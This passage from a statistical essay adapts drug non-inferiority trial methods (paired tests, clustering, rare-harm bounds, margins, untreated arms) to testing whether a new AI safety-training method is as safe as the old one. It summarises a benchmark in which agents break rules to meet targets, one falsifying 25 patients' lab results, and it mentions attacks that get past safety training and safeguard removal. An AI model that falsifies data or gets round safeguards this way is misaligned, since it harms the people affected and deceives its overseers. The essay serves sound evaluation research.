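The formula above treats the two arms as separate samples. If both models answer the same 5,000 requests, the developer can compare them request by request, which usually gives a narrower interval. Suppose both models fail on 70 requests, B alone fails on 45, A alone fails on 30, and neither fails on the other 4,855. The totals are still 100 failures for A and 115 for B.

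Only the 75 requests on which the models disagree affect the comparison. With *b* failures by B alone and *c* by A alone, the standard error of the difference is

√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n* = √(75 − 15²/5,000) / 5,000 ≈ 0.17 percentage points

Pairing narrows the interval from (−0.27, +0.87) to (−0.04, +0.64). An unpaired trial would need about 14,000 requests per arm to be as precise. The paired trial still does not show non-inferiority at a margin of 0.5, but it would at 0.7.

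*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired analysis for language models generally, as a way to reduce variance without collecting more data. The size of the reduction depends on how much the models' failures overlap. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models on capability tests and found that the variance of the paired difference is often about *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is one model's score. That is half the unpaired variance, and it would reduce the number of requests in the first row of the table from 4,120 to about 2,060. A and B disagree on only 1.5% of requests, so comparing them would require about 1,580.

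Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use the disagreements to test whether compressing a model has made it less accurate. Under their exact one-sided version of McNemar's test, if neither model is worse, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. For A and B, the chance of at least 45 out of 75 going against B would be about 5.3%, so the test would narrowly fail to flag B at the usual 5% level. That result would not justify approving B, because the test has no margin. A non-inferiority trial needs the paired interval instead. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies this rule to the accuracy of decision models, with a preregistered margin of 2 points. It counts a method as more efficient if its outcome is non-inferior and a paired interval shows that it uses less of some resource. A developer would make the same kind of case for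 a cheaper B.

Kübler and colleagues also advise dropping test items on which the models are unlikely to disagree, and they cut one benchmark nearly in half while keeping most of the disagreements. In a safety trial, this would change the meaning of the margin, because 50 extra failures are 1 percentage point on 5,000 requests but 2 points on 2,500. The trial would also miss any failures by B on the discarded requests, and a new training method could fail on requests that the old one always handled.

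### Similar requests and repeated answers

Similar requests add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If a test set contains ten rewordings of each question, a model that fails on one rewording will probably fail on others. Miller adapted a standard remedy from the social sciences, the clustered standard error, which treats each group of related questions as an independent unit. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On a mathematics test that repeated each question in several languages, it was almost twice as large. Translating harmful requests into several languages would create the same problem.

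When requests come in groups of *m*, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between groups. In a paired trial, ρ is calculated from the differences between the models' scores, so it can be lower than the correlation in either model's failures. The next table shows the case where the 5,000 requests come from 500 templates with ten versions each.

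| Analysis | ρ | 95% interval (points) | B non-inferior at 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 0 | −0.27 to +0.87 | shown |
| Unpaired | 0.1 | −0.48 to +1.08 | not shown |
| Paired | 0 | −0.04 to +0.64 | shown |
| Paired | 0.1 | −0.17 to +0.77 | shown |
| Paired | 0.74 | −0.64 to +1.24 | not shown |

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a correlation as high as 0.74 between one model's scores on school mathematics problems generated from the same template. The standard deviation of the score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when they came from only ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Coding tasks from the same software repository had a typical correlation of only about 0.03, so a developer has to measure ρ for its own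 requests.

Clustered methods are unreliable with few groups because the data then contain little information about how groups differ. In Qiu's tests, resampling whole templates gave intervals that covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. When all 40 coding tasks came from one repository, the intervals never covered the true score. Estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval accordingly worked better, covering the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the mathematics problems. A developer can estimate ρ from past trials of the current method.

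Correcting for clustering can change a conclusion. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, each rule produces about 45 questions. The design effect is about 40, so the correction widens the interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points, and three leading models become statistically indistinguishable. If a test set has no labels for related requests, developers can group requests by the similarity of their text, as *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) does. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for two models on clustered data.

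Several answers to the same request are also a cluster. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the answers to them. In one of its measurements, counting the answers separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

Repeated answers are still useful if the developer averages them for each request first. With *K* answers per request from each model, Miller's formula for the variance of the paired difference is

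(ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/*K* + σ<sub>B</sub>²/*K*) / *n*

Here ω² is the variance, across requests, of the true difference between the models, and σ² is the average variance among one model's answers to the same request. Averaging repeated answers shrinks only the σ² terms, which Wang found were usually larger than ω² on capability tests. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 2–4 points.

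Suppose half of the variance in the paired trial of A and B comes from randomness in the answers. With ten answers per request and the same observed difference of +0.3, the interval would run from +0.05 to +0.55. The trial would then show that B is non-inferior at a margin of 1 point and also less safe than A.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this noise. He gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the randomness within questions but triples the variance between them, which repeating the questions cannot reduce.

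Collecting more answers per request also does not make up for having few requests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST, the US standards agency that published the report, notes that the two need different estimates of uncertainty. The estimand for A and B concerns a population of requests, so ω² always contributes to the uncertainty.

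### Harms too rare to count

When a model gives no harmful responses at all, the usual standard error is zero, which would imply that its rate is known exactly. It is better to calculate an upper limit, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no harmful responses to *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After 5,000 requests without a harmful response, the limit is 0.06%. With the 2.5% error rate used in the trial, the limit is about 3.7/*n*, or 0.074% for the same 5,000 requests.

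The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this idea to any number of events. Its upper end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of harmful responses or fewer, and its lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more. Kaur applies it to Anthropic's published result for Claude 2, which gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The exact interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, whereas the usual approximation gives an upper end of 2.4%. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but reported only the number of prompts, so readers cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful.

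A limit on B's own rate can sometimes establish non-inferiority, because B cannot be worse than A by more than B's whole rate. For a margin of 1 in 20,000, the developer would need about 74,000 requests to B without a single harmful response. This is far fewer than the 840,000 per arm in the first table, but it works only if B almost never responds harmfully. If B's true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no harmful responses in 74,000 requests is less than 1 in 1,000.

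A small test can easily miss a rare harm. Kaur calculates that if the true harm rate is 1 in 1,000, a 520-prompt benchmark would show no harm 59% of the time.

Two methods published in 2026 get more information from each sample. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and reweight the results to estimate how often the original gives harmful answers. They estimated probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from about 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling needs. The method reduces only the number of answers needed for each request, so a trial would still need many different requests.

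In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer that holds with certainty. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of its text. Their algorithm searches the continuations most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds, so the true probability of harm is at least that sum. For one request about bomb ingredients, ordinary sampling from a small Llama model found no harmful answers and gave an interval from 0 to about 5%. With the same amount of generated text, the search gave a certain lower limit of 6 in 10 million.

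Such a bound can refute a claim that a model never gives a certain kind of answer, but it cannot establish non-inferiority, which requires an upper limit on B's rate. Each bound also covers only one fixed prompt and depends on the rule for recognising harm, which in this experiment was a short list of forbidden terms.

### When the incumbent is close to zero

A new method cannot reduce the harmful compliance rate below zero, so the largest improvement a superiority trial could detect shrinks as the current method's rate approaches zero. At 90% power, showing that B has halved a low rate *p* takes roughly 63/*p* requests per arm, or about 3,100 when A's rate is 2%, 63,000 when it is 0.1%, and 630,000 when it is 0.01%.

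Even a perfect new method, B, may not be shown to be superior if the current method, A, rarely fails. When there are no failures by B alone, the exact paired test gives a one-sided p-value below 2.5% only if A fails on at least six requests where B succeeds. If A fails on only five of 5,000 requests, no new method can be shown to be superior on that test set.

The developer can leave more room for a measurable improvement by testing on harder requests. If the current method fails on 20% of them and the new one on 10%, about 260 requests per arm are enough to show superiority. The conclusion then applies only to those hard requests, so the developer has to argue separately that it matters for ordinary ones.

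In a non-inferiority trial with a fixed margin, however, harder requests increase the number of observations needed. If both methods fail 20% of the time, ruling out a 1-percentage-point increase in the failure rate takes about 34,000 requests per arm, eight times as many as when both fail 2% of the time. A 1-point increase also means something different at the higher rate, so the developer cannot reuse the margin from the easier test.

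Asking the same question many times can also expose differences between models. Angell and colleagues put 313 undisguised harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they answered once with their most likely words. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. An approximate unpaired interval for this 10.1-point difference runs from 3 to 17 points. A developer worried about persistent attackers would learn much more from the second comparison, but its estimand is the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 attempts, not the average harmful compliance rate.

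Attacks that adapt to the model's answers can help too, but they are easy to miscount. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. The attack must also be of a strength that succeeds much more often against an unsafe model than a safe one. If it succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one, a single failed campaign is strong evidence of safety, but if it succeeds 90% of the time against both, a failure is no evidence either way.

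### Nine pairs of old and new models

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models with their predecessors. The benchmark has 40 scenarios in which an AI agent can reach a performance target only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Some agents reported the shortfall, but one changed the laboratory results of 25 other patients to make them eligible. Each scenario has two versions, one that demands the result and one that only encourages it. A panel of AI judges decided whether the agent had deliberately broken the rules.

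The share of runs with such violations fell in five families and rose in four. Two of the increases were clear. Grok's rate rose by 22.8 points (95% interval 11.3 to 34.8) and GPT's by 14.9 points (95% interval 4.9 to 26.2). The other seven changes could be noise, but that doesn't establish that those successors were about as safe as the models they replaced. A non-inferiority test checks which of the seven have enough evidence to rule out an increase as large as a chosen margin. The margins used here, 5 and 10 points, are only illustrative.

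| Family | Change (points) | 95% interval | Non-inferior at 5 points | Non-inferior at 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 | doubtful | shown |
| Minimax M | −6.6 | −15.0 to +1.8 | shown | shown |
| Gemini Pro | −11.8 | −26.0 to +2.3 | shown | shown |
| GLM | −5.4 | −20.0 to +9.3 | not shown | shown |
| Qwen (large) | −6.7 | −22.3 to +9.6 | not shown | shown |
| Kimi K2 | +1.2 | −11.2 to +15.0 | not shown | not shown |
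| Qwen (small) | +4.5 | −11.8 to +21.2 | not shown | not shown |

Kimi's rate barely changed, but the data are compatible with an increase of 15 points. Gemini's rate fell by nearly 12 points. This estimate is too uncertain to prove an improvement, but the data exclude a rise of more than 2.3 points.

The narrow interval for Claude Opus understates the uncertainty in its result. Li and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the 40 scenarios. The new model had no violations, so no resample could contain one, and the upper end of the interval could not rise above zero. Their Clopper-Pearson calculation gives an upper limit of 8.8% for the share of scenarios with a violation. This limit excludes an increase of 10 percentage points but not one of 5.

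The analysis already pairs models by scenario and clusters the two versions of each scenario. When Li and colleagues compared Grok 4.20 with the small Qwen3.6 model, the models' separate intervals overlapped, but the paired difference was 19.1 points, with an interval from 5.2 to 32.9 that excludes zero. Severity scores from 0 to 5 also showed changes that a count of violations missed. For GLM, Minimax and Gemini, average severity fell by more than the noise.

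Successive models differ in more than their safety training, and Li and colleagues state that the benchmark cannot support causal claims about training. The benchmark is also too small to test narrow margins. If a pair of models showed as much variation as the two Kimi models but had no true difference between them, a trial would need about 750 scenarios to exclude a loss of 5 points with 90% power, and about 19,000 to exclude a loss of 1 point.

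## Deriving a margin from what the incumbent achieves

Drug regulators start from the established drug's effect over placebo and then decide how much of that effect a new drug may lose. The FDA calls the whole effect M1 and the largest clinically acceptable loss M2. If a new drug is worse than the established one by less than M1, it must still have some effect, provided the established drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones.

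M2 is normally smaller than M1, because FDA would not usually accept a new drug that loses most of the established drug's benefit. The ethical objection to a placebo arm also applies to such a drug. M2 can never be larger than M1, even if the established drug has a small effect and doctors would regard a larger difference as unimportant.

Investigators estimate M1 from past placebo-controlled trials. They use the lower end of the 95% confidence interval because an estimate that is too high could let a useless drug onto the market. FDA did this when it evaluated reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In past trials, the established drug, streptokinase, lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the interval was 2.1 points, which became M1. FDA wanted a new drug to keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The INJECT trial ruled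 out an increase in mortality of that size, and FDA approved reteplase.

Some industry statisticians think M2 is unnecessary. EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, responded to the FDA's 2010 draft in *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"*. It argued that a drug tested against placebo only has to beat placebo, so a drug tested against an established one should not have to meet a stricter standard just because the trial design differs. It added that companies with different advisers would arrive at different values of M2. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the final 2016 guidance kept M2 without redefining it. The federation's argument has some force when a new drug is added to the existing options. It is much weaker when a developer replaces training method A with method B, because users can then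 no longer choose the model trained with A.

### The fixed-margin and synthesis methods

Let *E* be the incumbent's effect as estimated from past trials, with standard error SE<sub>H</sub>. Let *d* be the new treatment's observed loss against the incumbent in the new trial, with standard error SE<sub>N</sub>. The preserved fraction, *q*, is the share of the incumbent's effect that the new treatment has to keep. The fixed-margin method has three steps:

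1. Take the cautious end of the historical interval, M1 = *E* − 1.96 SE<sub>H</sub>.
2. Choose *q* and set the margin at M2 = (1 − *q*) × M1.
3. Run the new trial and declare non-inferiority if *d* + 1.96 SE<sub>N</sub> is below M2.

Since it uses one 95% interval for the old trials and another for the new one, statisticians also call it the 95%-95% method.

In an example from EMA's draft guideline, the comparator's estimated effect from past trials is 13 points on a clinical scale, with an interval from 10 to 16, so M1 is 10. If the new treatment must preserve 60% of the effect, the margin is 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. The 60% is a minimum, because it assumes that the comparator's true effect is only 10. If the true effect is 13, a loss of 4 points preserves 69% of it. In the new trial, the treatment scores 5 points higher than the comparator, with an interval from 1 point lower to 11 points higher.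 The largest plausible loss is therefore 1 point, which is within the margin, so the treatment passes.

The synthesis method never calculates a margin. It treats the old and new results as parts of a single estimate and declares success if

*d* + 1.96 √[SE<sub>N</sub>² + (1 − *q*)² SE<sub>H</sub>²] < (1 − *q*) *E*

The fixed-margin rule can be rearranged into the same form as the synthesis method, except that it adds the two standard errors, SE<sub>N</sub> + (1 − *q*) SE<sub>H</sub>, instead of taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The sum is always larger, so the fixed-margin method is harder to pass. In EMA's example, the standard errors are 3.06 for the new trial and 1.53 for the old ones. The interval for the new treatment's effect over placebo is 9.0 to 27.0 with the fixed-margin method and 11.3 to 24.7 with the synthesis method.

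The synthesis method is more efficient than the fixed-margin method if the incumbent's effect over no treatment is the same now as when it was measured (the constancy assumption). The synthesis method makes no allowance for a decline in that effect, while the fixed-margin method's larger standard error provides some. EMA therefore considers it necessary to preserve a fraction well above zero when investigators use the synthesis method. FDA recommends the fixed-margin method for ruling out a loss of M1 and accepts the synthesis method for M2.

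Olivas-Martinez, Gao and Janes (2025), in *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives*, calculated how much protection the fixed-margin method adds in a planned HIV prevention trial. The incumbent is cabotegravir, a long-acting drug that prevents an estimated 92.8% of infections, and a new product would have to preserve half of its effect. With the synthesis method, the chance of wrongly passing a product stays within 2.5% only if cabotegravir still prevents at least 92.8% of infections. With the fixed-margin method, it stays within 2.5% as long as cabotegravir prevents at least 85.0%. For 90% power to approve a product that prevents 95% of infections, the fixed-margin method needs about 11,000 women, compared with about 5,800 for the synthesis method.

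The choice of method can also decide whether a drug passes. For the REPLACE 2 trial of bivalirudin, Fleming calculated the largest increase in the odds of death, heart attack or urgent repeat procedure that would still preserve half of the standard drugs' benefit. It was 19% with the fixed-margin method and 30% with the synthesis method. Bivalirudin failed both tests because the trial could not exclude an increase of 32%, but a drug with an upper limit of 25% would have passed only the synthesis test.

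### Half of a very large effect

Safety training can have a much larger effect than most drugs. Suppose past tests found that method A cut harmful compliance from 40% to 2%, an effect of 38 percentage points with an interval from 36 to 40. M1 is then 36 points. A rule that preserves half of the effect would set the margin at 18 points, so a model trained with B could comply with 20% of harmful requests, ten times A's rate. By contrast, the 1-point margin preserves (36 − 1)/36, or about 97%, of A's effect.

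EMA warns in its draft that a comparator's large effect does not by itself make a large loss of that effect clinically acceptable. Requiring a new treatment to preserve a fraction of the comparator's effect is a sound way to establish that it beats placebo, but justifying the loss takes a separate argument about how the extra failures would affect people.

The custom of preserving half of the incumbent's effect is partly practical. FDA explains that cardiovascular trials seldom demand more because they would become too large to run, and that a stricter M2 may be appropriate when the incumbent's effect is large enough to make it feasible. A developer can usually obtain a few thousand more test requests far more easily than a hospital can recruit a few thousand more patients, so developers have little reason to adopt a convention that reflects the difficulty of recruiting patients.

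The margin also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. Investigators often measure drug effects as ratios and preserve half of the effect on a logarithmic scale. Method A reduces harmful compliance to one twentieth of the untreated rate, so preserving half of its effect on that scale means reducing compliance to 1/√20, or 22%, of the untreated rate. Model B could then comply with 8.9% of harmful requests. This limit is stricter than 20% but still more than four times A's rate, and investigators could truthfully describe either rule as preserving "half of the effect".

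Olivas-Martinez and colleagues argue that the usual rule can be too strict for very effective drugs. To preserve half of cabotegravir's effect on the logarithmic scale, a new product would have to prevent at least 73.2% of infections. They propose an alternative minimum of 30%, which earlier placebo-controlled trials used, because a less effective product could still do a lot of good if it were cheaper or easier to take. Many women at risk do not receive cabotegravir or do not keep taking it, so their realistic alternative may be no protection. This argument is hard to apply to alignment training because model B's users would otherwise have model A.

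The choice between the two statistical methods hardly matters when the margin is as tight as 1 point. With the observed difference of 0.3 points and 5,000 requests per arm, B preserves at least 97.6% of A's effect by the fixed-margin method and at least 97.7% by the synthesis method. The results are close because both methods multiply the uncertainty about A's effect by (1 − *q*), which is only about 0.03.

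M1 is more useful as an upper limit on the margin when the incumbent has a small effect. If the untreated model shows a harmful behaviour in 2.8% of tests and the model trained with A shows it in 2.0%, A's whole effect is 0.8 points. A margin of 1 point would then be larger than M1, and a model with no safety training could pass a large enough trial. A developer who applies one margin to many kinds of harm should check it against the incumbent's effect on each.

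### Whether the incumbent's effect stays constant

Medical investigators judge the constancy assumption by comparing the patients, their other treatments, the dose and the definition of the outcome in the new trial with those in the old ones. An effect can fade even when the drug has not changed. FDA describes six trials of aspirin after a heart attack, published between 1974 and 1980. In five of them, mortality was 17% to 30% lower with aspirin than with placebo. In the largest, with about 4,500 patients, mortality was 12% higher with aspirin, although that difference could have been due to chance. FDA concluded that aspirin could not serve as the comparator in a non-inferiority trial on mortality.

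Antibiotics are a closer parallel to safety training because bacteria adapt to them. Fleming gives the example of vancomycin, which once cured many infections that are now caused by bacteria resistant to it. A trial that compares a new antibiotic with vancomycin in patients who carry resistant bacteria might find the two equally effective when neither works. Safety training faces opponents who adapt on purpose, and its measured effect could change in at least three ways.

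*Attacks improve.* People who want harmful answers look for prompts that get past the safety training. An untreated model would often have complied anyway, so these prompts raise its compliance much less than a safety-trained model's, and the difference between the two shrinks. For example, the DACE model failed far more often once an automated attacker could rewrite the requests.

A new base model may decline more requests before any safety training, perhaps because its pretraining data contain refusals by older chatbots. That leaves less for safety training to achieve. The new model may also have abilities that the old training did not cover, as Anthropic found when models trained mostly on chat began to act as agents.

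*Old test requests leak into training data.* A model that has learned to refuse those requests will look safer on the test than on new requests of the same kind. The past estimate of A's effect is then too high, and so is any margin derived from it.

The table gives invented figures for each case. The last two columns show how much of A's effect would remain if B were worse than A by exactly the margin.

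| Situation | Untreated rate | Rate after A | A's effect (points) | Remaining with an 18-point margin | Remaining with a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 40% | 2% | 38 | 53% | 97% |
| Stronger attacks | 45% | 30% | 15 | none | 93% |
| More cautious base model | 15% | 1% | 14 | none | 93% |
| New requests instead of leaked ones | 40% | 10% | 30 | 40% | 97% |

In two of the four rows, an 18-point margin would allow B to be less safe than a model with no safety training. The 1-point margin still preserves most of the effect in every row, but it was not derived from M1, so it needs a justification that doesn't depend on what A achieves.

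Measuring the effect as a ratio solves part of the problem. In trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mortality on placebo fell over the years as general care improved, so a drug could lower it by fewer percentage points. The relative reduction was more stable, so FDA switched to ratios for later drugs of this type. A ratio would also help with the more cautious base model in the table, where A's rate is 7% of the untreated rate, close to the original 5%. It would not help against stronger attacks, where A's rate is 67% of the untreated rate.

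A larger historical test does not solve the problem either. Fleming points out that the fixed-margin method corrects for variability, whereas a broken constancy assumption causes bias. The correction is 1.96 times the standard error of the old estimate, so it shrinks as the old test gets larger. If a developer had tested A and the untreated model on 100,000 requests each, sampling error would lower M1 by only 0.3 points, from 38 to 37.7. A new kind of attack could reduce the true effect far more, and the margin would allow for almost none of that reduction.

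To cover such doubts, FDA prefers adjustments to M1 that address a specific concern and use available data, and it advises against automatic cuts, such as halving M1. A developer could keep an old model trained with A, run newly discovered attacks against it and its untreated counterpart, and lower M1 by the measured loss in A's effect. Several past trials are better than one because they show how much A's effect varies between base models and sets of requests. When there is only one, FDA suggests using the cautious end of a wider confidence interval, such as 99%.

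Investigators can also bias M1 by choosing which past trials to count. In one of Fleming's examples, a lung cancer trial found almost identical survival with pemetrexed and an established drug, docetaxel, so the evidence that pemetrexed worked at all depended on how well docetaxel worked. Past trials had tested docetaxel in nearly 600 patients, but the trial's designers based their estimate on about a sixth of them, who had unusually good results. Fleming presumes they excluded the others because some had received a higher dose than the new trial used, and because the control group in one past trial had received other cancer drugs, which might have hidden part of docetaxel's effect. But the designers knew the results when they made the choice. A developer with a dozen old safety benchmarks could similarly pick the one on which A looked best. Writing down the selection rule and counting every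 past test that meets it would reduce the temptation.

### Measuring the effect again with an untreated arm

A three-arm trial compares the new treatment, the incumbent and placebo at the same time. It measures M1 under current conditions, so there is no need to assume that the incumbent's effect has stayed constant. Ethical objections often rule this design out in medicine. EMA suggests it mainly for illnesses that pass or progress slowly, where a short period on placebo does no lasting harm, and for incumbents whose effect varies too much between trials to support any margin.

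AI developers don't have this difficulty as long as they test the untreated model in isolation. This is the main advantage of their setting over medicine. The model's harmful answers should go only to a grader, and a model acting as an agent should work in a simulated environment with no connection to real systems.

The developer puts the same requests to three models: one trained with B, one trained with A and one without the safety training under test. They first compare each trained model with the untreated one, because a method that doesn't improve on it isn't worth adopting. This comparison also shows whether A still has roughly the effect it had in earlier tests, which is one check that the trial can detect a less safe model. They then compare B with A.

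A developer who wants to test a preserved fraction can do so directly. If *p*<sub>U</sub> is the untreated model's harmful compliance rate, B preserves more than a fraction *q* of A's effect when

*p*<sub>B</sub> − *q* *p*<sub>A</sub> − (1 − *q*) *p*<sub>U</sub> < 0

With the rates from the running example and *q* = 0.97, the left-hand side is 2.3 − 1.94 − 1.2 = −0.84 points. If each model answers a separate sample of 5,000 requests, the standard error is 0.29 points and the upper end of the 95% interval is −0.28, so B preserves at least 97% of A's effect. At *q* = 0.98 the upper end is +0.10, so we cannot conclude that B preserves at least 98%. The standard errors from the synthesis method do not apply here because both comparisons use the A arm, so the two estimates are not independent.

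The untreated arm can be small because its rate has a weight of only 0.03 in the formula at *q* = 0.97. Cutting the arm from 5,000 requests to 500 moves the upper end of the interval from −0.28 to −0.26. The estimate of A's own effect becomes less precise, with its interval widening from 36.6 to 39.4 points to 33.7 to 42.3 points, but it is still precise enough to confirm that A still works and that a 1-point margin is far below M1.

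Even a three-arm trial measures the effect only for the requests and attacks it contains. If users find a new attack a month later, the developer has to test all three models against it. With an up-to-date M1, the developer must still choose M2 by deciding how much of the effect it will allow B to lose.

### The gap between safety-trained and untreated models

The largest differences in published comparisons exceed 38 points. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared models from two open-weight families with versions of the same models from which they had removed the safeguards. They asked both versions open-ended questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks and used an automated grader to decide whether the model had complied.

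The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the questions about biological weapons, and the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%, a gap of up to about 90 points. A rule that preserved half of that gap would accept a model that helped with about half of all requests about biological weapons.

Llama-3.3-70B was an exception. Even with its safeguards intact, it complied much more often than the other Llama models, so its safety training achieved less. Drug investigators sometimes estimate M1 by pooling trials of closely related drugs, but FDA warns them not to rely too heavily on the assumption that those drugs have similar effects. A developer who estimated M1 for Llama-3.3-70B from the other Llama models would have overestimated it.

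M1 also depends on the size of the model. Dombrowski and colleagues define the "safety gap" as the difference in effective dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards. They estimate those capabilities by multiplying the compliance rate by the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. On the biology questions, scores rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed them. At the same compliance rate, the largest model is therefore about one and a half times as dangerous as the smallest by this measure. The safety gap widened with size in both model families, so an M1 measured on a small model would not hold for a large one. The measure is a rough proxy, since the knowledge questions are harmless and a model may be worse at answering dangerous ones.

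A model stripped of its safeguards can be a poor placebo because it differs from one that never had safety training. Some removal techniques train the model to comply, which may raise its harmful compliance above the untreated rate and make A look more effective than it is. They can also damage the model. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. If the trial counts an answer as harmful only when it gives substantial help, a damaged model will look safer than an undamaged, untreated one, and A will look less effective than it is. These two errors may not cancel out. A second technique, which edits the model without retraining it, left answer quality almost unchanged, so it avoids at least the problem of damage.

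The raw base model has a different weakness. It may not follow instructions, so it can fail to help with a harmful request because it fails to help with most requests. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same project, notes that its framework is designed for chat models and may need changes to work on base models.

A better untreated arm is a model that goes through all of production post-training except the safety training. It learns to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and differs from A's model only in the training under test. Developers can build such a model easily when safety training is a separate stage with its own data, but it is harder with a method like OpenAI's safe-completions, which rewards safety and helpfulness together. The developer would then have to train the untreated model on the helpfulness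 score alone and define "untreated" this way in the trial plan.

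## How much loss of safety could be acceptable

An untreated arm gives the developer an upper limit for the margin, about 36 percentage points for method A, but no reason to choose 1 point over 0.1 or 10. That choice depends on how many extra harmful answers people could tolerate and how much damage each one does. For the same reason, EMA wants the margin in a safety comparison to be justified on clinical grounds, such as an acceptable increase in risk.

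### Medical trials that put a limit on harm

Drugs for type 2 diabetes lower blood sugar, but a new one might worsen cardiovascular disease, the leading cause of death among these patients. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) asked companies to compare heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths between patients on the new drug and a control group on a placebo or another treatment. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio should be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, FDA would generally require another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

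The guidance does not explain the choice of 1.3 or 1.8. BioCentury's *Diabetes safety test* (2008) described the rule as a compromise between safety advocates, who wanted large cardiovascular trials before approval, and their critics. When FDA later asked its advisers to review the rule, it treated a result below 1.3 as grounds for concluding there was "no unacceptable increase in cardiovascular risk". If 20 in 1,000 patients would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke each year, a ratio of 1.3 means 6 more, and a ratio of 1.8 means 16 more.

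The FDA wrote that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of its confidence interval was below 1.8. An interval around 1.5 that ended just below 1.8 would start at about 1.25, so it would be evidence of real harm.

FDA's draft *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the rule after just over eleven years because none of the completed trials had found more cardiovascular events caused by blocked blood flow, and some had found fewer. The draft sets no limit on the ratio but recommends a minimum amount of exposure to the drug, including at least 4,000 patient-years in late-stage trials and at least 1,200 patients who are over 65 or have heart or kidney disease. If a specific concern arises, a company may still have to record enough events to rule out a meaningful risk.

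The FDA also required safety trials of long-acting beta-agonists, inhaled drugs that keep the airways open in asthma. An earlier trial had recorded 13 asthma deaths with one of them, salmeterol, and 3 with placebo. The new trials added these drugs to an inhaled steroid and counted deaths, intubations and hospital admissions due to asthma. They used the hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in the two groups, and the top of its confidence interval had to be below 2.0 for adults and adolescents but 2.675 for children. In the AUSTRI trial of salmeterol, with 11,679 adults and adolescents, the ratio was 1.03, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.66. In VESTRI, with 6,208 children, it was 1.28, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.27, which met the children's limit but would have failed the adult one.

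The PRECISION trial compared the painkiller celecoxib with naproxen and ibuprofen in 24,081 arthritis patients at raised cardiovascular risk. It began after a related drug, rofecoxib, had left the market because of heart attacks and strokes. To count as non-inferior, celecoxib needed an estimated hazard ratio of at most 1.12, with an upper confidence limit of at most 1.33. The analysis restricted to the time when patients were taking the drug allowed an upper limit of 1.40. Against naproxen, the estimated hazard ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.13.

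The amount of evidence a trial needs depends heavily on the limit. If two groups of equal size have the same true risk, the trial needs about 4(*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)²/(ln *R*)² events in total to show that the risk ratio is below *R*. The table uses 90% power.

| Trial or rule | Limit on the ratio | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
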